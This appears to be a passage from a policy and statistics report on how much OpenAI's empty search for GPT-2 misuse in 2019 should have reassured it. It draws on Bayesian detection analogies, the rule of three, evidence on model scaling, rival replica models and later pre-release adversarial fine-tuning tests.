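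OpenAI could produce a fairer estimate from its own files. For each network it has banned, its staff could check whether anyone had discussed the operation beforehand in the kinds of forums they read in 2019. If, hypothetically, they found such discussion for eight of 40 networks, that would suggest forum reading catches about a fifth of operations of this sort. The estimate would still leave out anyone who never used ChatGPT, and it would require investigators to record how each case began. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, AI laboratories should report on threats routinely, as social media companies already do. Such reports would be more useful for this estimate if they stated what first led investigators to each network.

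## How much an empty search should change a belief

How far finding no misuse should lower an estimate of misuse depends on how likely misuse seemed before anyone looked and how likely the monitoring was to reveal it. For example, reading forums might reveal one abusive operation in five. Ecologists, vets and search teams regularly make this kind of calculation, but OpenAI never published either probability.

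### When finding nothing is evidence

Statisticians often warn that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Altman and Bland (1995), in a paper of that title, applied the warning to clinical trials that find no significant difference between two treatments. Many such trials are too small to detect a difference that matters. In one, researchers compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation they reported had called for 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but if one had really been better by the margin they considered worthwhile, they had only a 5% chance of getting a significant result.

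Researchers who use the conventional threshold also get a significant result about 5% of the time when the treatments don't differ. So this trial was about as likely to come out negative whether or not the treatments differed, and its negative result provided almost no evidence.

The slogan is wrong if taken literally, though. Someone who opens a small fridge and sees no milk has excellent evidence that there is none. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 for reading the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is usually not much evidence of absence. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely an empty search is if the thing is absent than if it is present.

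Another way to defend the slogan is to call something "evidence" only when those probabilities have an objective basis, such as tests of an instrument. Finding no misuse could then give OpenAI a reason to worry less without counting as evidence, because nobody had measured how often its monitoring worked. The calculation is the same under either definition, but its inputs are much less reliable without such tests.

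### Two ways to find nothing

Let the prior, *p*, be the probability that someone assigns, before looking, to people misusing GPT-2. Let the detection probability, *d*, be the chance that monitoring would reveal the misuse if it existed. Assume that OpenAI never reports misuse when there is none. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review methods for showing that herds and countries are free from an infection. They explain that people who test cattle for disease usually make the same assumption because they investigate any positive result until they have confirmed it or shown it to be false. OpenAI would presumably have checked a suspected phishing campaign in the same way.

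OpenAI can then come up empty because misuse exists and the monitoring misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or because there is no misuse, which has probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pd*. The probability of misuse after an empty search is the part of that total in which misuse exists:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an empty search if misuse occurred, divided by its probability if none did. This equals 1 − *d*, because an empty search is certain when there is no misuse to find. Multiplying the prior odds of misuse by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the prior odds are even and *d* is 0.8, the updated odds are 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%.

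| Belief in misuse before the search | After it, if *d* = 0.05 | After it, if *d* = 0.3 | After it, if *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 64% |

If monitoring had only a 5% chance of detecting misuse that existed (*d* = 0.05), finding none should barely change a reader's belief that misuse occurred, whatever that belief was before. If *d* was 0.8, it should lower most people's belief considerably. The largest drop is 38 percentage points, from about 69% to 31%.

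Ecologists run the calculation backwards to decide how thoroughly to search. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, imagine two islands where managers have put out rat poison, covering one island completely and leaving large gaps on the other. If equal searches find no rats on either, managers should still be more confident that the rats are gone from the fully covered island, because they had better reason to think so before searching. Someone who is 90% sure that the rats are gone needs an empty search with a 53% chance of finding rats, if any remain, to become 95% sure, and one with a 91% chance to become 99% sure. By the same arithmetic, someone who puts the chance of GPT-2 misuse at 30% needs monitoring with about an 88% chance of detecting misuse if it occurred (*d* = 0.88) before an empty search lowers that estimate to 5%.

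The value of *d* depends on how much there is to find. It is easier to find one of many rats than the last one, so Ramsey and colleagues specify how many survivors the search should be able to find, usually the fewest possible. Defining *d* for GPT-2 likewise requires specifying an amount of misuse, because OpenAI was far more likely to hear about at least one spam operation if there were a hundred than if there was only one. Meletis and colleagues say investigators should decide in advance what counts as a case, which population and period to cover, and what level of infection they want to be able to detect. Of these, only the period is reasonably clear for GPT-2.

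### Doubts about the search itself

Search teams use the same rule to find lost aircraft. An Air France airliner fell into the Atlantic in June 2009, and nearly two years of intermittent searching failed to find the wreck. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they scattered 75,000 possible positions over the area. They multiplied the weight of each position by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance that earlier searches would have found a wreck there, and then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This shifted weight from well-searched places to poorly searched ones. Using the resulting map, a new expedition found the wreck after a week of undersea searching.

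In one of the failed searches, ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the plane's recorders for 31 days and heard nothing, either because the wreck was somewhere else or because the beacons weren't working. According to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the ships would very likely have detected working beacons. The correct method is to update both explanations together, so that silence raises the probability of broken beacons as well as the probability that the wreck was elsewhere.

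Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's forum monitoring is equally likely to be good (with a probability of detecting misuse of *d* = 0.8) or very poor (*d* = 0.05), and that the prior probability of misuse is 50%. One empty search lowers the probability of misuse to about 37% and raises the probability that the monitoring is very poor from 50% to 62%. If the same people search the same forums again and find nothing, the probability of misuse falls only to 32%. Treating the two searches as independent, each with the average detection probability, would wrongly give 25%.

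OpenAI monitored for misuse of GPT-2 during the three pauses between releases, but these were not three independent searches. If its staff were reading the wrong forums in the spring, they may well have made the same mistake in the autumn.

Adding a different method helps more than repeating one. In *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a parasitic tapeworm, researchers multiplied together each animal survey's chance of missing it. If forum reading had a 30% chance of revealing some misuse of GPT-2, and conversations with security experts had an independent 10% chance, the chance that both would miss it would be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the combined *d* would be 0.37. The tapeworm researchers started from a 50% chance of infection even though nobody had ever recorded the parasite in those countries, so the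 lack of earlier sightings didn't settle the question before they counted the surveys.

### An example by tier

Using a single *d* for all misuse hides the biggest difference in OpenAI's monitoring, which is that people who organise in public are much easier to notice than a state agency. The numbers in this example are illustrative guesses, not estimates of what happened in 2019.

| Actor tier | Chance of misuse before | *d* | Chance of misuse after |
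|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | 30% | 0.6 | 15% |
| Moderately skilled | 30% | 0.3 | 23% |
| Advanced persistent threat | 20% | 0.02 | 20% |

The empty search halves the chance of misuse by low-skilled people but barely changes the chance for advanced persistent threats, which falls from 20% to 19.7%. If the tiers are independent, the chance that at least one of them is misusing GPT-2 is still 47% after the search, down from 61% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8).

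On these numbers, OpenAI could fairly write that the threat from unskilled abusers looked less immediate, but a reader who concluded that nobody was misusing GPT-2 would be wrong almost half the time. Finding nothing also shifts suspicion towards the people OpenAI couldn't watch, just as it did towards the places that ships had searched badly. If there is any misuse, the chance that an advanced group is involved rises from 33% to 42%.

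The independence assumption is questionable, and dropping it strengthens OpenAI's case. All the tiers might leave GPT-2 alone for the same reason, such as its text being too poor to be worth the trouble. Suppose there is a 50% chance that GPT-2 is useful to abusers. If it is, the chances of misuse in the three tiers are 60%, 60% and 40%, and if it isn't, they are all zero. This gives each tier the same prior as before. But now finding no misuse by trolls is evidence that GPT-2 may be useless to everyone, so the chance of misuse by an advanced group falls from 20% to about 14%, even though OpenAI could barely observe such a group. The chance of any misuse falls from 45% to 28%.

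How much we can infer about states from seeing no misuse by trolls depends on whether both want the same things from a language model. A state may find it worthwhile to pay staff to correct the output, whereas a troll working alone would probably give up. The lack of observed misuse by trolls is therefore weaker evidence about what states are doing than assumed in the example.

### Eleven weeks of waiting

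So far *d* has been the chance of noticing misuse that is already going on. OpenAI also needed to know whether people would misuse a model later, since it couldn't withdraw a released model. Here an empty search is informative only if the misuse would have started by the time of the search, so *d* becomes the chance that misuse begins within the pause, multiplied by the chance that someone then notices it.

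Suppose GPT-2 is going to be misused eventually, that the median delay before the first case is one year, and that the first case is equally likely to start in any week that the model has so far gone unmisused. The chance that it starts within *t* years is then

1 − 2^(−*t*).

The 774M model was public for 11 weeks before OpenAI released 1.5B, so *t* = 11/52 and the result is about 14%. Even perfect monitoring would have caught only about one in seven of the first cases that were eventually going to occur. If OpenAI noticed 60% of the cases that had begun, *d* would be about 0.08, and a 30% prior would fall to 28%.

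The answer is sensitive to the assumed one-year median. With a median of three months, about 44% of first cases would fall within the pause. The smallest model, 124M, had been public for almost nine months by November, long enough to cover about 39% of first cases under the one-year assumption, so OpenAI's record for it was much more informative than its record for 774M.

Assuming a constant rate probably gives OpenAI's empty search too much weight, because abusers have work to do before they start. Solaiman and colleagues themselves called fitting such tools into a malicious operation "a slow process". If an abuser has to complete two steps in turn, such as adapting the model and then building a way to send its output, each at the same constant rate, and the median total is still a year, only about 5% of first cases begin within 11 weeks. In one real case, Max Weiss began sending his Medicaid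 comments about 36 weeks after OpenAI released the model he used. One student's experiment can't establish a typical delay, but Weiss didn't need to persuade a boss or find a buyer first.

New abusers may start after each search, which also limits what continued monitoring can achieve. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of polio monitoring in Australia, shows that repeated negative findings build confidence only up to a ceiling when the disease can be reintroduced. In an invented example for GPT-2, each period brings a 5% chance that lasting misuse begins and a 30% chance of detecting it if it is present. However many searches find nothing, the probability of misuse just after the latest one never settles below about 12%. If the chance of detection is smaller than the chance of new misuse, as it could easily be for advanced groups, confidence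 doesn't build up at all.

### The rule of three

There is a well-known way to put a limit on a risk that nobody has yet seen happen. In 1983 the statistician James Hanley and his co-author Abby Lippman-Hand published the "rule of three": if an event has happened in none of *n* cases, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the three comes from. If the rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none solves

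(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05,

and for *n* above about 30 the solution is close to 3/*n*.

Eypasch and colleagues wanted to restrain surgeons who boasted of perfect records in keyhole operations. None of the published series they examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the results were still compatible with a risk of 4 to 120 in every 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series.

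A perfect record can even fail to show that something new is as safe as what it replaces. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in 167 patients, so under the rule its risk could still be as high as 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old dye.

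The rule assumes that people notice every event. If they notice each one with probability *d*, the rate of noticed events is *rd*, and the limit on the true rate becomes 3/(*nd*).

Applying this rule to GPT-2 would require *n* and *d*, but OpenAI published neither. One case could be a download, a user or a month of use, and it isn't obvious which. The rule also requires independent cases, and users who share code and instructions aren't independent.

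The limit on the number of abusers, unlike the limit on their share of users, does not depend on *n*. With 10,000 users and a *d* of 0.05, the limit on the share is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 60 people. With a million users, the limit on the share is a hundred times lower, but the limit on the number is still 60. In general, the limit on the number is about 3/*d* when *d* is small. At a *d* of 0.02, OpenAI could have found nobody while about 150 separate abusers were active. Publishing the number of downloads would therefore have done little to help estimate the number of abusers without some idea of *d*.

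### From a probability to a decision

Two people can agree on the probability of misuse and still disagree about releasing the model. Let *q* be the probability that releasing 1.5B leads to serious misuse, *L* the harm that would follow, and *B* the benefit of releasing now instead of later. If nothing else matters, OpenAI should release when

*q* × *L* < *B*.

Suppose *q* is 20% and the benefit of release is 10 units. If the harm would be 30 units, the expected loss is 6 and OpenAI should release. If the harm would be 100 units, the expected loss is 20 and OpenAI should wait. If OpenAI could recall the weights at the first sign of trouble and avoid 90% of that harm, the expected loss would be only 2 and it should release. OpenAI could not recall them, which is why some people wanted stronger evidence for releasing than for waiting.

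People who eradicate pests face a similar choice about when to stop looking. Ramsey and colleagues describe managers who declare success once the probability that the species has gone passes 95% or 99%, a rule that is easy to explain but uses an arbitrary threshold. Managers can instead stop when the cost of further searching plus the expected cost of being wrong is lowest. *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* applies this second method to two sites in Japan, where monitoring cost 40,000 yen a month. The researchers put the cost of letting the ants escape at about 60 times that amount for one site and 88 times for the other. The cheapest policy was to stop after 33 months at the first site and 36 at the second. Continuing until managers were 99% sure would have raised the expected cost by more than a fifth.

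OpenAI would have struggled to estimate the cost of a disinformation campaign as precisely as that of an ant infestation, but it could still have stated roughly how much harm it feared from the 1.5B model and what probability of that harm it would accept. Critics could then have disputed the harm and the probability separately.

Altman and Bland were uneasy about basing public health decisions on a lack of evidence. Doctors can reasonably refuse a new treatment until someone shows that it works. But when officials do nothing about a possible hazard because there is "no evidence" of harm, Altman and Bland ask whether anyone has looked properly. They think the case for a proper study grows with the seriousness of the effect and the number of people exposed. OpenAI had set itself a high standard on both counts by warning in February about large-scale deception.

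Using pessimistic numbers throughout can backfire, as Winkler and colleagues show. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. That pessimistic rate gives a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, based partly on what medical experts told them, gives 5.3%, so being pessimistic about the test understated the risk to Casey by a factor of almost three.

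An analyst who deliberately picks a low *d* for OpenAI's monitoring has the same problem. A low *d* keeps the estimated probability of misuse high, which favours holding the model back, but it also makes another round of the same monitoring less valuable, which favours releasing the model now. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the best available estimate instead of a conservative one, keeping track of the whole range of uncertainty, and leaving the caution for the decision itself.

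### Are the numbers just invented?

Nobody measured the priors or detection probabilities in these examples. A sceptic could reasonably object that the formula makes guesses look like results, and that OpenAI was more honest in simply writing "minimal evidence of misuse". The choice of prior matters especially when nobody has seen the event. Winkler and colleagues found that priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral gave upper limits for the new dye ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. With only ten patients, the upper end would have been 24%.

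Stone and colleagues also had to rely partly on judgment, since, as they point out, nobody can repeat a plane crash 1,000 times and record where the wreckage falls. They combined three accounts of the crash, weighting them 35%, 35% and 30% after talking to the French investigators. Their success is encouraging, but it gives only limited support to similar calculations about GPT-2. One of their accounts drew on nine earlier accidents, and they could check their estimate once the wreckage was found. OpenAI had no comparable set of past cases, and nobody has since produced a full list of who misused GPT-2.

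A better defence of the guesses is that anyone can change them and see which ones matter. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the example with three independent tiers.

| Change to the example | Chance of any misuse after an empty search |
|---|---|
| no change | 47% |
| *d* for low-skilled abusers falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 52% |
| *d* for moderately skilled abusers rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 41% |
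| *d* for advanced groups rises from 0.02 to 0.3 | 44% |
| prior for advanced groups falls from 20% to 10% | 41% |
| prior for advanced groups rises from 20% to 40% | 60% |

The prior for advanced groups makes the most difference, and reading forums could barely improve it. Someone who wanted to know whether anyone was misusing GPT-2 would have done best to spend the next hour with a threat analyst. OpenAI's question was narrower, about people who couldn't train their own model, and the most useful step for answering it was to get better at noticing moderately skilled abusers, such as people who write spam tools. Both conclusions could hold even if the 47% is wrong, although a very different set of guesses could change them.

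Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to relying on probabilities alone. Geologists who study the distant past often draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they didn't much expect to find any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. OpenAI could have done the same by asking why nobody seemed to be writing spam code. If it had interviewed people who sell spam tools and learned that GPT-2 was too slow or too expensive, that would have been more informative than several more months of finding nothing.

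OpenAI could also have measured *d*, the chance that its monitoring would catch a campaign, instead of guessing it. Ecologists run experiments to measure how often searchers find a weed that is present. Similarly, OpenAI could have asked a partner to run some harmless campaigns that imitated real abusers' behavior and language, without telling the monitoring staff. Weiss's comments were in effect one such trial, and OpenAI apparently missed them. A single miss proves little, since even monitoring that catches 95% of campaigns will miss one in 20. But if the staff had missed 30 planted campaigns out of 30, the rule of three would have put *d* below about 10%, too low for an empty search to be very reassuring.

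## Whether a smaller model's record says anything about a larger one

Even if OpenAI's monitoring had caught every misuse of the 774M model, the result would have applied only to that model. To treat it as a reason for releasing the 1.5B model, OpenAI also needed some idea of how misuse changes as a model grows. The dispute over GPT-2 had been about size from the start. In February 2019, Howard pointed out that OpenAI's claim was about scale, namely that a larger model might cause serious harm before people had time to think about it. The full GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, GPT.

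### Gradual growth or a threshold

If misuse grows gradually with model size, so that a model with twice as many parameters attracts about twice as many abusers, then a finding about 774M can be scaled up to 1.5B. If OpenAI could be confident that fewer than 60 people were abusing 774M, it could expect fewer than about 120 to abuse 1.5B over a similar period. The smaller model's record would therefore limit how much misuse to expect from the larger one, though 120 abusers may still be too many.

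Abusers might instead find a model useless until its text reaches a certain quality, and start using it as soon as it does. In that case, OpenAI would find no misuse of a model just below the threshold, whether the next model was harmless or would be misused. If OpenAI knew that 774M was below the threshold, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and finding no misuse of 774M shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely 1.5B is to be misused.

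Nobody knew whether there was a threshold, or where it would be. The next table shows an invented example with a threshold at an unknown point.

| Possibility | Before monitoring | After perfect monitoring finds nothing | After monitoring with *d* = 0.3 finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a smaller model is already good enough for abusers | 30% | 0% | 23% |
| 1.5B is the first that is good enough | 10% | 14% | 11% |
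| even 1.5B isn't good enough | 60% | 86% | 66% |

If monitoring is perfect and finds no misuse of the smaller models, the chance that 1.5B is any use to abusers falls from 40% to 14%, but the chance that it is the *first* useful model rises from 10% to 14%. The second figure matters more for the decision to release, because abusers who can already use 774M gain less from 1.5B. So if misuse has a threshold, a clean record for the smaller models is a slight argument against the safety of releasing 1.5B.

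OpenAI expected misuse to increase as output became more reliable and coherent, but it didn't predict whether the increase would be gradual or sudden. Solaiman and colleagues explained that OpenAI had staggered the releases because larger models tend to produce coherent text more reliably. Since OpenAI expected the larger models to differ from the smaller ones in a way that made misuse more likely, finding no misuse of the smaller models could give it only limited reassurance about the larger ones.

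An individual abuser probably does face something like a threshold. If it takes *c* seconds to check one output and a share *u* of outputs is usable, each usable message costs *c*/*u* seconds of work. The model saves time when

*c* / *u* < *w*,

where *w* is the time it takes to write a message by hand. Max Weiss kept about 48% of the Medicaid comments he read. At his survey respondents' pace of 13.5 seconds each, that comes to 28 seconds for each usable comment, surely less than he would have needed to write one. He was past his threshold with the smallest GPT-2. Someone who wants to send a million phishing emails without reading them needs a much higher *u*, and might not have been satisfied even with 1.5B.

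Because abusers differ so much, total misuse could rise fairly gradually even if each of them starts using the model suddenly. But a shared tool can lead many people to start at once. The easy public interface that Solaiman and colleagues worried about could do this even if the model were no larger. Gradual growth therefore seems a better guess for people who do their own programming than for people who wait for somebody else's tool.

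### How much better the largest model was

The best evidence about the step from 774M to 1.5B comes from Kreps and McCain, who surveyed people about GPT-2's stories of a seized North Korean ship. In an early experiment, they had a person pick the most readable three or four stories out of every 20. People found the chosen 355M stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the 774M and 1.5B stories credible around 75% of the time, statistically similar to real New York Times articles, and one 774M story scored higher than the real article. Because a person chose the stories, the experiment showed what a propagandist with an editor might achieve but didn't test how credible unselected stories would be.

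Kreps and McCain therefore removed the editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program stripped out stray advertisements and similar clutter. The researchers recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

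| Model | Average credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | not applicable |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the gain from the second was less than a third of the gain from the first. The difference between 774M and 1.5B was not statistically significant. If abusers mainly want readers to believe a story, this suggests the last release gave them only slightly more than they already had. OpenAI reasonably counted the small gain in favour of release.

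The study can't show that the two largest models were equally good, though, just as the small trials Altman and Bland discussed couldn't show that two treatments were. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about two points, which is a guess, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from the second-largest model to the largest would run from about −0.2 to 0.6, so that gain could have been nearly as big as the one before it. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. They also surveyed people about each model in turn, starting with 355M, so news about North Korea between surveys could have affected the comparison.

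An average also doesn't show how good the best stories are, which matters to anyone who generates many and uses only a few. Of the 200 people who read 1.5B's stories, 19 gave a perfect score, compared with 14 for 774M. The numbers who gave a 9 were also 19 and 14. Kreps and McCain concluded that 1.5B's advantage came mainly from its best output. That's plausible, but a difference of five people could easily be chance, and their earlier experiment with hand-picked stories had found no clear advantage.

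Accuracy varied more between the models than believability or clarity did, but readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. This helps explain why the scores were so close. It also makes it harder to argue that abusers ignored the smaller models because the text was too poor, since the 355M model may already have been good enough for this kind of deception.

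All the stories continued the first sentence of one New York Times article. A phishing email or a product review might have given a different result. Kreps and McCain didn't fine-tune the models, although the Middlebury Institute found that fine-tuning on a narrower subject tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. They also didn't measure several things that would matter more to a spammer than a fifth of a point in credibility: how much the text cost to produce, how many stories were unusable, and whether the quality would hold up over thousands of messages.

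### Possible but unseen

The Middlebury researchers checked whether the output of each of their extremist models matched its intended ideology. They compared the characteristic words in the output with those in the model's source texts, and used a program to group the outputs by topic. The groups largely matched the ideologies, but occasionally a model produced text supporting a position that appeared in its source texts only to be criticized.

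Fake reviews and Weiss's comments were possible even with the 124M model, at a time when OpenAI's monitoring was finding no misuse. The lack of known cases must therefore mean that few people wanted to misuse the models, that they hadn't got round to it, or that nobody noticed. If there was a threshold, it was whether a model was worth the trouble, and a better tutorial or a new political campaign could make a model worth the trouble months after its release.

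The experiment didn't compare model sizes, so it says little about how 774M differs from 1.5B. It also didn't test whether the text would persuade or recruit anyone. The researchers worried mainly about volume. They thought extremists who flood online discussions might need little more than text that roughly fits the conversation and takes their side. A larger model might add very little for that purpose, which would be a reason to worry less about releasing 1.5B but more about the models OpenAI had already released.

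### Other people's large models

While OpenAI was holding 1.5B back, others were building similar models. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them kept their largest models private. The chip-maker NVIDIA trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters but published only the code, and the companies Hugging Face and AI21 held back larger models in deference to OpenAI. Four other projects released a model about the size of 1.5B before November or nearly did.

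| Model | Announced in 2019 | Largest version public | Compared with GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | late May | September | specialised in news, easier to direct |
| Leahy's replica | June | never | much weaker |
| OpenGPT-2 | 22 August | 22 August | slightly weaker |
| CTRL | September | September | slightly larger, easier to direct |

The team behind Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, took less than two months. Their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), puts the cost of training the largest version at $25,000 over two weeks, plus $10,000 to collect the news articles. The team at first withheld this version from the public, but Rowan Zellers sent it to researchers who emailed him. According to Shevlane, Zellers checked them by searching for their names on Google. The team published it in September on the grounds that several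 similar models were already available.

Connor Leahy, the Munich student, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own 1.5B model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355M. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online account of the episode, quotes his estimate that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google provided the main computing for free, and Leahy told Shevlane it was worth about $43,000. He kept the 1.5B model private after his conversation with Buck Shlegeris.

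His model also performed much worse than OpenAI's. In his *Addendum* he compared the two on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. On one, OpenAI's 1.5B model scored 18.67 and his scored 43.79, and the gap was wider on the other two. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. Parameter count is therefore an unreliable guide to what an abuser can do with a model, and we can learn little about one 1.5B model from another's record unless the two write about equally well.

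Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, a much better replica, two days after OpenAI released 774M. The two Brown University students who led the work had no previous experience with language models and adapted Grover's code. They put the cost of training at about $50,000. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had used $500,000 worth of free computing in all, most of it wasted because the first of the ten models they trained was the best. He thought someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. Shevlane reports that OpenGPT-2 generally predicted text slightly worse than OpenAI's 1.5B but better than 774M.

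Salesforce released CTRL the following month. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was the largest language model yet made public, according to the accompanying paper, *CTRL* (2019). Users could specify the kind of text they wanted, such as a product review with a given star rating. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to abusers, so CTRL removed one of the obstacles to misuse they had described.

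Shevlane estimates that without staged release, a malicious person could have downloaded a model like 1.5B about four to seven months earlier. The range presumably depends on which of these models count as equivalent and whether a large Grover sent by email counts as available. The same delay would be much harder to achieve today. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes code that trains the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for that price.

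### Seventy-five days with a public 1.5B model

OpenGPT-2, a replica of GPT-2's 1.5B model, was public for 75 days before OpenAI released the original, only two days less than the 774M model had been. Replicas weakened the case for withholding GPT-2, and they also meant that OpenAI no longer had to rely entirely on smaller models to judge how people would use one of about 1.5B parameters. Anyone waiting to abuse a model of that quality could have started in August.

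It is less clear whether anyone would have noticed misuse of OpenGPT-2 or CTRL. Solaiman and colleagues described looking for interest in "weaponizing language models", not just GPT-2, and reported no "significant action" towards misusing such models since the first release. If someone had posted a plan to use OpenGPT-2 or CTRL on one of the forums they monitored, OpenAI would presumably have counted it. But they reported no finding specific to either model, and a team that had spent months looking for "GPT-2" could easily have paid less attention to a rival with a different name.

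To monitor CTRL's use, Salesforce asked users to email a dedicated address explaining what they were doing with the model. It also planned "active observations", which *CTRL* does not describe further. Inviting emails is a good way to learn about unexpected but honest uses, but a spammer would not write in. The paper came out with the model, so it contains no results from this monitoring.

The announcement of OpenGPT-2 includes no plan for monitoring. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the head of the Google programme that supplied the computing had wanted a quiet release, because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. Fewer people would try to misuse a model that few had heard of, so a record of no misuse would be less reassuring for it than for GPT-2.

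The time was also short, since only about 13% of first cases would begin within 75 days under the one-year median delay assumed earlier. The replicas therefore gave OpenAI only a little evidence about the right size of model. CTRL could have been the most informative, because it gave abusers who had rejected GPT-2 as uncontrollable a reason to try again.

### Testing the withheld model

A developer can test a larger model before releasing it, rather than guess what it would do from a smaller model's record. OpenAI did some of this in 2019, when Kreps and McCain studied text from the 1.5B model while it was still private. Their survey was more direct evidence about that model than anything OpenAI could learn by watching how people used the 774M model.

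OpenAI went much further in 2025, before publishing two open-weight models called gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the more capable model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

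The altered model generally performed worse than o3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, the altered model did slightly better than the open-weight models that people could already download. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

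Wallace and colleagues tested the larger model. Their result probably covers the smaller one too, because an attacker can usually do less with a smaller model from the same family. With GPT-2, OpenAI made the riskier inference, from the smaller model to the larger. Testing the larger model also works whether misuse grows gradually with size or jumps at a threshold, because it measures that model directly. And the developer can run the test while it can still withhold the weights.

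Such tests can also miss dangerous capabilities, because the testers may not try hard enough or may try the wrong things. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited, their tools were fairly simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an early version of the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR remained concerned that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders had no threshold in 2019 either, because OpenAI never specified how much misuse of 774M would stop the next release.

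A fine-tuning test also can't show whether anyone wants to do harm with a model, or reveal harmful uses that the testers never considered. Wallace and colleagues tested for catastrophic risks in two fields. A model could pass all their tests and still be excellent at writing spam, fake reviews or abuse, which were OpenAI's worries about GPT-2. Harms like these often depend less on what a model can do than on whether people will bother to misuse it, which monitoring can sometimes detect.

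Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a gradual increase in risk. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring public models to a dangerous level without any single release being a clear jump. Kreps and McCain's scores show this pattern on a small scale. The last gain was only 0.19 points, but the total gain since the 355M model was 0.84. OpenAI could have released ten models in steps of 0.19 and called each step small, even though the gains would have added up.

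Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) repeat that warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They consider testing under harmful fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release, largely because developers can see little of how a model is used afterwards. They suggest monitoring abuse of similar models that companies host themselves and checking publicly shared altered versions, but acknowledge that these steps still leave developers with an incomplete view. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. If so, even a thorough test of a small model could understate the danger of a large one.

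Tse and colleagues still recommend releasing some models in stages, but the stages in their example, GLM-5.3, differ from GPT-2's. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then a wider group got access, including through an API, and the weights became public only after the safety evaluations were complete. Because people used the same model throughout, the developer did not have to extrapolate from one size to another, though it still had to extrapolate from users it could observe and cut off to people who would run the model in private. That is also a big step, but a developer who can read prompts during the earlier stages has much more evidence than OpenAI had with the 774M model.

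OpenAI could have run a useful test of the last step for GPT-2 fairly easily, by timing a few people as they produced 1,000 usable spam messages with a fine-tuned 774M and then with a fine-tuned 1.5B. If the larger model had cut the work from 28 seconds per message to 25, few spammers would have changed their minds. If it had cut the work to almost nothing, because the messages no longer needed checking, OpenAI would have found a threshold that it could not have found by reading forums about 774M.
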